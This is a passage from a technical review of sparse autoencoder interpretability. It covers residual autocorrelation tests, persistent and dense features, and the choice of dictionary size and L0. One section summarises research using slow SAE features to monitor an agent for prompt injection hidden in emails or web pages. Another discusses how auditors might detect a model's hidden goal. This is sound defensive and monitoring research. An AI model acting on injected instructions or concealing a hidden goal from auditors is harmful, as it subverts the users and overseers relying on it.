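In the heated room, a correlation between the residual and an earlier input means that the model lacks a term for that input. For an SAE, it means that $x_t$ contains something long-lasting that the SAE has failed to encode fully on this token. Before the SAE receives $x_t$, attention has already copied into it whatever the network carries forward to that token. The residual, $x_t - \mathrm{SAE}(x_t)$, depends only on $x_t$, so earlier tokens can't add any information once $x_t$ is known.

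For example, suppose the French signal has strengths 3, 3, 1 and 3 on four consecutive tokens, and the SAE drops any strength below 2. The French feature's activations are then 3, 3, 0 and 3, and the missing 1 goes into the residual, where the feature's activation on the previous token helps to predict it. The dictionary isn't missing any concept, and an auditor who read the whole passage would still see that it was French. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly, which supports this explanation.

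Earlier features might predict the residual only because the SAE repeats the same error from token to token. If an SAE always underestimates the strength of a French feature by a tenth, and French usually continues from one token to the next, then the feature's strength on the previous token will predict the shortfall on the current one. The mostly positive weights fit both explanations. A researcher could separate them by adding the current token's features to the regression and checking whether the earlier ones still improve the prediction, but Luo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

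Their control also can't separate the effect of a lasting topic from that of links between neighbouring tokens, because using unrelated text removes both. On Pythia, a fifth to a quarter of the gain remains at lag 32, which could come from content that stays constant through a document. Mencattini and colleagues' control handles this better because it draws random patches from the same image. The equivalent for text would take the earlier features from a distant part of the same document.

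### Giving each feature a memory

To capture the lasting content, Luo and colleagues designed the Persistent SAE, which gives each feature $j$ a learned persistence $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. The encoder produces sparse strengths $a_j$ as usual, but the decoder works from a running average of them:

$$h_{j,t} = a_{j,t} + \lambda_j\,\big(h_{j,t-1} - a_{j,t}\big)$$

With $\lambda_j = 0.5$, a strength of 4 on one token followed by zeros carries forward as 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. Training raises $\lambda_j$ if carrying the feature forward helps to reconstruct later tokens. Most features faded very quickly. The median $\lambda_j$ was about 0.13 on Pythia-160M, and only 5 per cent of features exceeded about 0.44. The features that faded slowly tended to follow subjects such as cosmology, and those that faded quickly responded to particular strings, such as a command in computer code.

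With the full running average, the Persistent SAE explained 93.3 per cent of the variance on Pythia and 72.5 per cent on Gemma, close to BatchTopK's 93.1 and 72.9. But the running average has around 500 non-zero entries per token instead of about 20, and most are small leftovers from earlier tokens. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest entries, the Persistent SAE explained less variance than BatchTopK, by 0.8 percentage points on Pythia and 2.8 on Gemma.

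Either way, the residual doesn't get noticeably smaller, but a person can find the slow content more easily. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to name the current subject. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.79 using the slowest 0.5 per cent of Gemma features and 0.52 using the same number of randomly chosen BatchTopK features. With all the features available, the scores were 0.83 and 0.79. Most of the subject information was therefore already in the ordinary BatchTopK SAE's features, but spread across many of them.

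Luo and colleagues also retrained Temporal Feature Analysis on Gemma and found that it explained only 62 per cent of the variance, whereas Lubana and colleagues had found that it performed about as well as standard SAEs. Luo and colleagues used about half as many training tokens, which might account for some of the difference.

Another approach, which engineers call pre-whitening, is to remove the predictable part before training. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, tried this on an image generator that refines a picture over many steps. Their method works like the ReSAEs for language models, except that the linear map runs from one step to the next instead of from layer to layer. Compared with an SAE trained on the raw activations, theirs explained more of what was new at each step (31 per cent instead of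 18) but less of the activations themselves (47 per cent instead of 58). An auditor would have to decide which kind of error matters more.

### Following a prompt injection

Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injection in AI agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts. They took records of a Llama 3.3 70B agent doing banking, travel and office tasks, and kept only attacks that had failed, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting a stolen payment. They fed each record to Gemma 2 2B, which acted as the monitor.

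A linear probe was trained on the last token of the untrusted text and applied unchanged to tokens up to 350 positions later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signals on the last token, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, where the 164 slow features kept a clearer signal.

The running average alone probably can't explain this. The slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list as examples have a persistence of 0.77 to 0.92. At 0.92, the average halves about every eight tokens, so less than 2 per cent of an activation remains after 50 tokens and essentially nothing after 350. Unless the probe relied on features with much longer memories, the same features must have kept reactivating. Luo and colleagues suggest that carried-over activation and reactivation both contribute. If reactivation accounts for most of the signal, Gemma's activations still contained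 it hundreds of tokens later, and averaging over neighbouring tokens made it easier to detect. Some of the signal could also come from later text in which the agent comments on the suspicious instruction.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred and pushed its activation along each probe's direction by 10 per cent of the activation's length. Slow features changed the answer the most and in the expected direction at every distance, while directions from standard SAEs had small or reversed effects. This is decent evidence that Gemma uses the slow content when it answers the question. We can't infer much about the agent from this, because it was a different model, and they acknowledge that they didn't test its behaviour. They also didn't probe the residual of a standard SAE, so it isn't clear how much of the lasting signal the standard features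 had lost.

### A whiteness test for SAE residuals

Nobody seems to have published the most basic whiteness test, which would correlate an SAE's residual on one token with its residual on earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues used earlier features as the predictor, so their correction can't detect a lasting concept that has no feature at all. The test wouldn't be expensive. With $e_t$ for the residual on token $t$, the simplest version is

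$$r(k) = \frac{\sum_t e_t \cdot e_{t-k}}{\sum_t \|e_t\|^2}$$

Reconstruction error changes with position, so a researcher should first subtract the average residual at each position and divide by the residual's typical length there. The first tokens need separate treatment because Gao and colleagues found that their activations can be more than ten times as long as the others. Delisle and Tan report reconstruction results both for all tokens and for tokens whose activations are below a length cutoff, and the same practice would work here.

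The raw value of $r(k)$ would still be hard to interpret, so it needs comparisons:

| Compare the residual with | What a correlation would reflect |
|---|---|
| The residual $k$ tokens earlier | Anything that lasts, from a phrase to a whole document |
| The residual several hundred tokens away in the same document | Language, topic and other content that stays constant |
| The residual at the same position in another document | A leftover average or an effect of position |
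| The residual $k$ tokens earlier, after removing what a linear map predicts from each token's own activation | Lasting content in the nonlinear error, such as weak features that fall below a threshold |

The activations' autocorrelation is also a useful baseline for the residual's. An SAE that returned the same vector for every token would leave a residual exactly as autocorrelated as the activations. A good SAE's residual should have autocorrelation much closer to zero.

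A single average over all dimensions could miss a great deal. Suppose a missing feature accounts for 1 per cent of the residual's variance and has a correlation of 0.9 from one token to the next, while the rest is white and equally strong in all 2,304 dimensions. Then $r(1)$ is only 0.009, but the correlation along the feature's own direction is 0.86. To find such directions, a researcher could search for the $v$ that maximises

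$$\frac{v^\top C_k\,v}{v^\top C_0\,v}, \qquad C_k = \mathbb{E}\big[e_t\,e_{t-k}^\top\big]$$

and then measure its correlation on new documents. The best directions would be candidates for lasting concepts that the SAE has missed, although someone would still have to work out what they represent.

The test across layers is harder to interpret, because the residual stream carries unencoded content forward, so neighbouring layers' residuals will almost certainly correlate. A better experiment would delete the residual at the earlier layer, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the residual at the later layer changes. A large change would show that the later residual depends on the earlier one. If the later residual still correlated with the deleted one, that would suggest that both SAEs fail on the same kind of content. Deletion could also change the later residual simply by producing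 unfamiliar activations, so the experiment should include a random change of the same size for comparison.

The test across tokens would be most useful to an auditor looking for behaviour that depends on something lasting, such as a hidden goal that stays active throughout a conversation. If the SAE missed the goal, the residual should be unusually autocorrelated in those conversations. A trigger that affected only one token would leave no such pattern. The auditor would need to calculate $r(k)$ for each conversation and read the ones with the highest values, because a few strange conversations would barely change a value pooled across thousands.

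## A dense component that sparse features miss

The tests so far check the residual for missed structure, but missed structure doesn't always end up there, because a flexible enough model can approximate a mechanism it has no proper term for. Suppose the temperature in the heated room follows $y(t) = 0.9\,y(t-1) + u(t)$, and the thermometer adds white noise. An engineer who allows only terms for present and past inputs can fit fifty of them, with coefficients of roughly 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These terms reproduce 99.997 per cent of the variance that the heater causes, and 1,000 noisy measurements wouldn't reveal the rest. The residual passes the whiteness and independence tests even though the model uses fifty terms for a single mechanism.

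An SAE could go wrong in the same way, because it assumes that every concept is absent from most tokens. Part of the activation may be present on nearly all tokens, like the dense term in Engels and colleagues' model. The SAE can leave that part in the residual or reconstruct it from features that don't correspond to anything separate in the network. In the second case, the residual is small even though the list of features is wrong.

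### What dense features do

SAEs learn some features that are active far more often than intended. Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. To test whether such features are an accident of training, they took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and deleted all the directions spanned by its dense features from the activations. A new SAE trained on the remainder learned very few dense features. Deleting the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect. The dense features therefore come from something in the activations, though it need not be dense itself.

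Most of the densest features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Feature strengths in a standard SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

Sun and colleagues found functions for several groups of dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words, or raise the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair lies largely in directions that have almost no direct effect on the network's output, yet its activation closely follows the entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions. The network rescales each activation vector to a standard length before using it, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks the other components. Deleting the pair's direction lowered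 the entropy, but the effect was much weaker when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed.

Some pairs seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from press conferences. Sun and colleagues pushed the activation towards one member of a pair, let the model continue the text, and had another model judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs they list, which had the strongest results, the verdict was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. An auditor who labels features by reading examples from many documents would probably mislabel these pairs.

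### Giving the dense part its own channel

Deng and colleagues, in work for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, added a small linear channel beside an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Leaving out constants, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = U V^\top x + W_{dec}\,f$$

where $f$ holds the sparse feature strengths, and $U$ and $V$ have 24 columns each. The channel compresses the activation's 2,304 entries into 24 numbers and expands them again, with no sparsity penalty. It has about 110,000 parameters, compared with 75 million for an SAE with 16,000 features. An ordinary SAE could need 24 active features on every token to carry the same numbers. That would be a large part of its allowance, since the SAE described on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, which covers the same layer, uses about 80 features per token.

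At matched sparsity, the channel reduced the number of dense features by up to 84 per cent. It also improved two benchmark scores that measure how well small groups of features capture known concepts. However, L0 doesn't count the channel's 24 numbers, so the version with the channel had 24 extra numbers to represent each token.

Delisle and Tan controlled for this when they removed only the dominant direction before training. With one fewer sparse feature to offset the extra number, their method kept 68 to 80 per cent of its improvement in reconstruction on three models, and 99 per cent on Qwen. That is reassuring, but 24 extra numbers give a much bigger advantage than one.

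The direct linear path in some transcoders is a similar channel. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tested one of this form:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

Without the $W_{skip}$ term, a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, as long as the same features stay active. The MLP can respond along many more. On Pythia-160M, inserting a transcoder without the term raised the loss by 1.23 per cent, and inserting one with it raised the loss by 0.73 per cent. Automatic descriptions of the features were also slightly more accurate with the term. On Gemma 2 2B, a transcoder with the term raised the loss by 0.53 per cent and an SAE raised it by 1.60 per cent, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the term.

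The linear path made little difference to how often features were active, unlike in Deng and colleagues' result. The two results don't conflict, because one concerns an MLP's output and the other the residual stream, but they suggest that adding a linear path won't always remove dense features.

Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of what the path carries to future work, so an auditor still couldn't read that content.

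### Why 24 dimensions can matter so much

Deng and colleagues found that removing the channel's component multiplied the model's loss by 7.5. They also tested whether a classifier could recover the topic of questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Removing the component reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.7 per cent to chance, but removing 2,048 sparse features aligned with the topics hardly changed it.

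The channel covers only about 1 per cent of the layer's dimensions, but they are the largest ones. Deng and colleagues identify its contents as the top principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and a few dimensions with extreme values. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 78 per cent of the variance in the same model's middle layer. If a component holds 78 per cent of an activation's squared length and is deleted, the rescaling step makes every other feature reach the later layers about 2.1 times as large as it would otherwise be.

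Extreme values also affect attention. They tend to occur on a few tokens, which then act as "attention sinks", attracting attention almost regardless of the text's content. Removing the extreme values could redirect attention throughout the later layers, so the component can be essential to the network even if it contains little information about the text.

### Are the ablations comparable?

Removing the top 24 principal components multiplied the loss by only 2.8, compared with 7.5 for removing the channel. The gap is rather odd, because Deng and colleagues describe the two sets of directions as geometrically almost identical, and removing nearly the same directions from the same activation should usually raise the loss by nearly the same amount.

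The larger figure, a 7.5-fold rise in loss, is also suspicious. Neuronpedia lists a loss of 2.94 for the intact model and 12.44 when the whole layer 12 activation is deleted. Guessing at random from Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give nearly the same loss, about 12.45. If Deng and colleagues started from a baseline near 2.94, that rise would bring the loss to about 22, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in four billion. Losing information can't by itself make a well-calibrated predictor do worse than guessing. Unless their baseline was below about 1.7, the removal must have made the network confidently wrong, and some of the damage comes from feeding it an unfamiliar activation.

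Two differences in how the components are removed could produce such a gap:

- Principal components describe variation around an average. If the activation's extent along a direction is always between 95 and 105, removing the variation changes it by at most 5, while removing everything along that direction changes it by about 100.
- The channel and the SAE only have to be right in total. If the true amount along a direction is 10, the channel might supply 15 and the sparse features −5. Subtracting the channel's output from the activation would then leave −5, which reverses the signal instead of deleting it.

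Removing the 787 sparse features most closely aligned with the component multiplied the loss by 2.9. Deng and colleagues conclude that the sparse dictionary encodes the component redundantly, so that other features still carry it. That follows if 7.5 is the right figure to compare with 2.9. But if the 2.8 for the principal components is the fairer comparison, removing the 787 features does about as much damage as removing the component itself, and there is no redundancy to explain. Using 787 features for 24 dimensions would still be inefficient.

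The topic result depends on whether the classifier is retrained after the removal. Suppose one coordinate is always 10, another is +1 for law and −1 for physics, and the classifier outputs "law" when their sum exceeds 10. Deleting the constant coordinate makes it output "physics" every time, so its accuracy falls to chance even though the other coordinate still separates the subjects. Chance accuracy from a retrained classifier would be much stronger evidence that the topic information is in the channel.

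A fair test would project the channel's directions and the principal components out of the same activations, keep the average in both cases, and retrain the classifier each time. It would also include 24 random directions as a control. The evidence so far that the component matters is good, but the evidence that it matters far more than the top principal components is weak.

### One direction, infinitely many dictionaries

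Delisle and Tan prove that an SAE can reconstruct a single direction perfectly in infinitely many ways. Let the activation be $a\,v$, where $v$ has length 1 and $a$ is positive, and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to $v$. Take two features with directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\;v + \sin\theta\;u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\;v - \sin\theta\;u$$

and give each a strength of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$, for any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees. Two more features can handle negative values of $a$. Every one of these dictionaries has a residual of zero, so no test on the residual could tell them apart.

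The false features can look more important than the real direction. Deleting one of the pair leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, while deleting both leaves $a^2$. At 80 degrees, deleting one feature therefore causes 8.3 times the squared error of deleting the whole direction, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's $u$ part. Delisle and Tan tested this on the 50 most important features in several models. They removed only the parts of those features outside the dominant direction, leaving that direction intact, and this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen.

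A penalty on strengths can favour the simpler answer, because the two strengths above add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when both features point along $v$. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred after retraining from another random start rose from 6 to 95 per cent. L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5, and the FVU outside the dominant direction from 0.1394 to 0.1387. The SAEs with and without the penalty are practically the same by these usual measures, but without it, most of the important features depend on the random start.

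Even features that recur across runs may be wrong, because SAEs that share a wrong assumption could produce the same error each time. With the penalty, 73 per cent of the top 50 features were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction, and the number of partly aligned features in the dictionary rose from 65 to about 1,300.

Researchers can also look for cancellation without retraining. For a group of features, Delisle and Tan add up the squared lengths of the contributions outside the dominant direction, then divide by the squared length of their sum. This ratio was 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups. For groups aligned with the dominant direction, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B to 457 in Qwen, where the contributions cancel almost completely.

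This affects anyone who selects features by importance. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the top 50. They never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they removed from the ranking any features aligned with the dominant direction, they succeeded in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases respectively. On Gemma 2 2B, the model that Deng and colleagues studied, the success rate was 64 to 65 per cent whether or not they removed those features from the ranking, so the problem seems mild there.

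### The case that dense features are ordinary

A dense feature could also be several sparse concepts that an imperfect dictionary has failed to separate. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Suppose ten unrelated concepts each occur on 5 per cent of tokens, and the SAE learns one feature that responds to any of them. That feature would be active on about 40 per cent of tokens, although no concept is dense. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment can't rule this out, because deleting the feature's direction might also remove much of what the ten concepts have in common.

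*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* offers theoretical support for blaming the dictionary. In its mathematical analysis, SAEs generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. The opposite pairs may also result from the design of common SAEs, which *AbsTopK* criticises for ruling out negative strengths. Allowing negative strengths might merge each pair into one feature, although that feature would be active even more often.

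Deng and colleagues' result on topics arguably fits this view better than their own. If the questions cover fifty subjects equally, law is absent from 98 per cent of them, so it is a sparse concept even though it is present on every token of a question about law. Twenty-four dimensions can represent fifty such concepts if their directions overlap. The channel may therefore contain ordinary features that happen to lie along high-variance directions.

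It's harder to explain every dense feature this way. Every token has a position in the text and every prediction has some uncertainty, so a network that tracks them has a value to store on every token. Sun and colleagues also found that changing the dictionary size or L0 neither removed the features aligned with the top principal components nor produced many more of them. The dense component is most likely a mixture of dense and sparse features. Training a small SAE on the channel's 24 numbers could test this. If a few labelled features per token reconstructed those numbers well on new documents, and the same features appeared from several random starts, much of the supposedly dense component would be sparse.

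## Choosing how many features to allow

Anyone who trains an SAE has to decide how many features the dictionary holds and how many may be active on each token (L0). Engineers call this kind of choice the model order. An SAE with the wrong settings can fit better than one that has all the right features, so a small residual is poor evidence that either number is right. SAE researchers have nonetheless mostly treated both numbers as free settings, with more features simply giving a smaller residual.

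### Error falls towards a floor

In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how both numbers affect the FVU of SAEs trained on GPT-4. With $n$ features in the dictionary and $k$ active on each token, it is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\log k \,-\, 0.017\log n \,-\, 0.042\log k\,\log n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\log k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't contain $n$, so it acts as a floor. With 128 active features, the floor is 0.177, and doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 14 per cent. The formula gives an FVU of 0.34 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.23 for one of 16 million. The floor makes up about three-quarters of that 0.23.

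Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor comes from unstructured noise. If so, the error on that noise would still fall as the dictionary grew, but so slowly that it would look constant across the dictionary sizes tried so far. The floor also drops from 0.199 to 0.177 when L0 rises from 32 to 128, so it partly reflects the limit on active features. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that nonlinear error stayed flat as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0.

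Larger language models make the problem harder. At a fixed L0, they need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. O'Neill and colleagues recall a striking example from Templeton and colleagues (2024). Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60 per cent of them. (Only 12 million of those features ever activated, so the effective dictionary was a good deal smaller.)

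### Curved features could use up the dictionary

A falling error might not even mean that the SAE is learning new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the spending of a budget. Concept $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and the SAE spends $n_i$ dictionary entries on it, which leaves an error of $L_i(n_i)$. Training then minimises

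$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If a concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, a single entry reconstructs it and a second adds nothing. A bigger dictionary then learns more concepts, starting with the most common. But for a concept that lies on a curve, such as the days of the week, each extra entry improves the fit a little. If the concept is common, an extra entry for it can reduce the total error more than an entry for a rare concept would.

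Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on each curved concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ dictionary entries represent it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts learned grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the size of the dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger learns about five times as many concepts. In a simulation with a single curved concept, a dictionary of 100 million entries learned only 3 million concepts. The total error still follows a smooth power law, so this shortfall would not be visible in the scaling curve.

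Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for points on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause the problem. When they also let the strength of the concept vary, which is probably more realistic, the SAEs used about two entries per dimension and then stopped improving. Many entries crowded along one curve would produce near-identical directions, but they found few of these in Gemma Scope dictionaries.

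Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They put it at 0.5 to 0.7 because the activation frequencies of Gemma Scope features fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. In their own formula that exponent is $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, which is evidence against the bad case. Curved concepts probably don't take up most of a dictionary, but the evidence is thin.

### How the wrong dictionary can fit better

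Setting L0 too low causes a more definite problem. Let A and B be perpendicular unit vectors that represent two concepts. Half of the activations are A, the other half are A + B, and the SAE may use only one feature per token. The table gives the squared error of two possible dictionaries on these activations and on B alone, which never occurs in the training data.

| Activation | True dictionary {A, B} | False dictionary {A, (A+B)/√2} |
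|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A + B | 1 | 0 |
| Training average | 0.5 | 0 |
| B alone, in new text | 0 | 0.5 |

When A and B occur together, the true dictionary has to drop one of them, while the false one reproduces A + B exactly by using its second feature at a strength of √2. The residual is then zero and would pass any test, and training will produce the false dictionary. The mistake appears only in text where B occurs without A. There the false dictionary can do no better than use its second feature at half the usual strength, which wrongly indicates that A is present too.

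Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in artificial data with 50 concepts, about 11 of which were present at a time. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88. At an L0 of 11, training recovered the true directions.

They also prove that if L0 is too low, training moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. If the direction for A tilts slightly towards B, it becomes $(A + \varepsilon B)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. On tokens where both concepts occur but the limit excludes B, the squared error falls from 1 to $(1-\varepsilon)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. On tokens with A alone, it rises from 0 to $\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. A tilt of 0.1 therefore lowers the error by about 0.20 on each token with both concepts and raises it by only about 0.01 on each token with A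 alone.

In their experiments, concepts that tend not to occur together also mixed, but with a minus sign. For example, a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative Harry Potter component. The proof as written produces only positive mixtures, so the evidence for negative ones comes from the experiments.

Setting L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but at 5 every feature was a mixture. The damage from a low L0 was also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

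Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that needs only the dictionary. It averages the overlap between every pair of the $h$ feature directions $d_i$:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If many features each contain a little of a common concept, their directions overlap more than unrelated directions would. Two unit-length features that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared direction, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine similarity of unrelated directions would average about 0.017 in absolute value.

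In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at identifying known concepts from small groups of features. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so many of the features researchers work with may be mixtures.

The diagnostic is better at ruling out low values of L0 than at picking the best value. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values. The diagnostic also requires training a series of SAEs. There may be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to activate too often and others still too rarely.

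An SAE can rank concepts correctly by strength and still get the strengths wrong. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that an SAE can misjudge how strongly each concept is present even if it has the correct dictionary and reconstructs every activation exactly. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, two concepts with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the SAE gives them strengths of 0.2 and zero and leaves no residual.

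### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest a more principled choice. Among SAEs with the same error, they prefer the one that describes the activations in the fewest bits. A rough upper limit for one token is

$$\text{bits} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each feature's strength and $D$ is the dictionary size. Lowering L0 leaves fewer strengths to record, but keeping the same error then usually takes a larger dictionary, and it takes more bits to specify an entry in a larger dictionary.

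For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the 768 raw entries of the activation at similar precision. At the opposite extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. The correct figure is about 2,006, so the ordinary SAE's advantage over this dictionary is much smaller than it is with their figure. The ordinary SAE also leaves 7 per cent of the variance unexplained, while the raw entries and the dictionary of texts describe the activation exactly.

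On images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs with larger dictionaries learned whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

A more exact version of the method adds up the entropy of each feature, which is the average number of bits needed to record whether it is active. This gives the right answer for A and B if the SAE may use both features at once. In the true dictionary, A is always active and needs no bits, while B is active half the time and needs one bit. In the false dictionary, both features are active half the time, so the total is two bits. The rough formula would still favour the false dictionary, which has fewer active features.

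But if the SAE is limited to one feature, the two dictionaries no longer have the same error, and the method can't compare them. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that description length can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

### Why AIC and BIC don't carry over

In the example of A and B, the two dictionaries have the same number of parameters, so AIC and BIC would both favour the false one because it has lower error.

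It also isn't clear how to count the data. The SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations have about 151 million weights. AIC adds a penalty of 0.60 if each token counts as one measurement, or 0.00026 if each of an activation's 2,304 entries counts separately. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other and the entries are correlated, so the right penalty is probably between the two.

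Counting parameters is no easier. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the order of an SAE's features changes its weights but not what it computes. Shuffling alone does little harm to BIC, because it only produces separate copies of the same solution. The cancelling pairs that Delisle and Tan describe are a bigger problem, because they fit equally well at any angle. The angle then counts as a parameter without affecting the fit, but the derivation of BIC assumes that every parameter affects it.

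An SAE also differs from an ordinary regression in a more basic way, because its input is the activation it has to reconstruct. Adding useless terms to a regression makes its predictions on new data worse, but allowing an SAE more active features generally improves its fit even on new text. With enough active features, it could copy any activation. AIC estimates error on new data, and for an SAE that error wouldn't rise when L0 is too high.

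### Different random seeds, different dictionaries

A researcher can also train the same SAE several times from different random starting weights and compare the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in another and counted the pair as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs shared 42 per cent, and across nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one.

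Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore probably misses concepts that another run would find.

The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose raised L0, which seems to conflict with the advice that most SAEs need a higher L0. Both could be right. With only one feature allowed, every SAE trained on the A and B data would learn the same false mixture, so the overlap between seeds would be perfect even though the feature was wrong. Google DeepMind also told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may make features look more reproducible than they are.

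The gap between fit and agreement across seeds can be large. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAE designs on Pythia-160M at an L0 of about 32. Its agreement score is 1 if the matched features in dictionaries from different seeds are identical.

| Design | Variance explained | Agreement across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84% | 0.82 |
| TopK | 90% | 0.78 |
| Matryoshka | 90% | 0.67 |
| MP-SAE | 96% | 0.51 |

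MP-SAE, the design with the best fit, has the lowest agreement. This may be partly because it learned 874 duplicate features, which make one-to-one matching harder. It scored the same as TopK on the study's other measure of consistency.

Training time matters too. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the dictionaries kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Their similarity levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

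The random level isn't zero because each feature is compared with its closest match among many. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when training is short, the reconstruction error can appear to have levelled off while the similarity is still within 1.5 per cent of the random level. Anyone who stops training at that point could end up with features that depend almost entirely on the seed.

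A brief rise in agreement can also be misleading. When Liu restarted features that had stopped activating, the similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts.

### Residuals on unfamiliar text

Fresh text is more useful for finding where a dictionary fails. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages. It left 28 per cent of the variance unexplained on general text, 43 per cent on chemistry and 55 per cent on Russian.

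The increase depends on the SAE as well as the text. The same researchers tested a Llama Scope SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which left 33 per cent unexplained on general text and 34 per cent on Russian, but 45 per cent on chemistry. An auditor can't assume that if one SAE handles a kind of text well, another will too.

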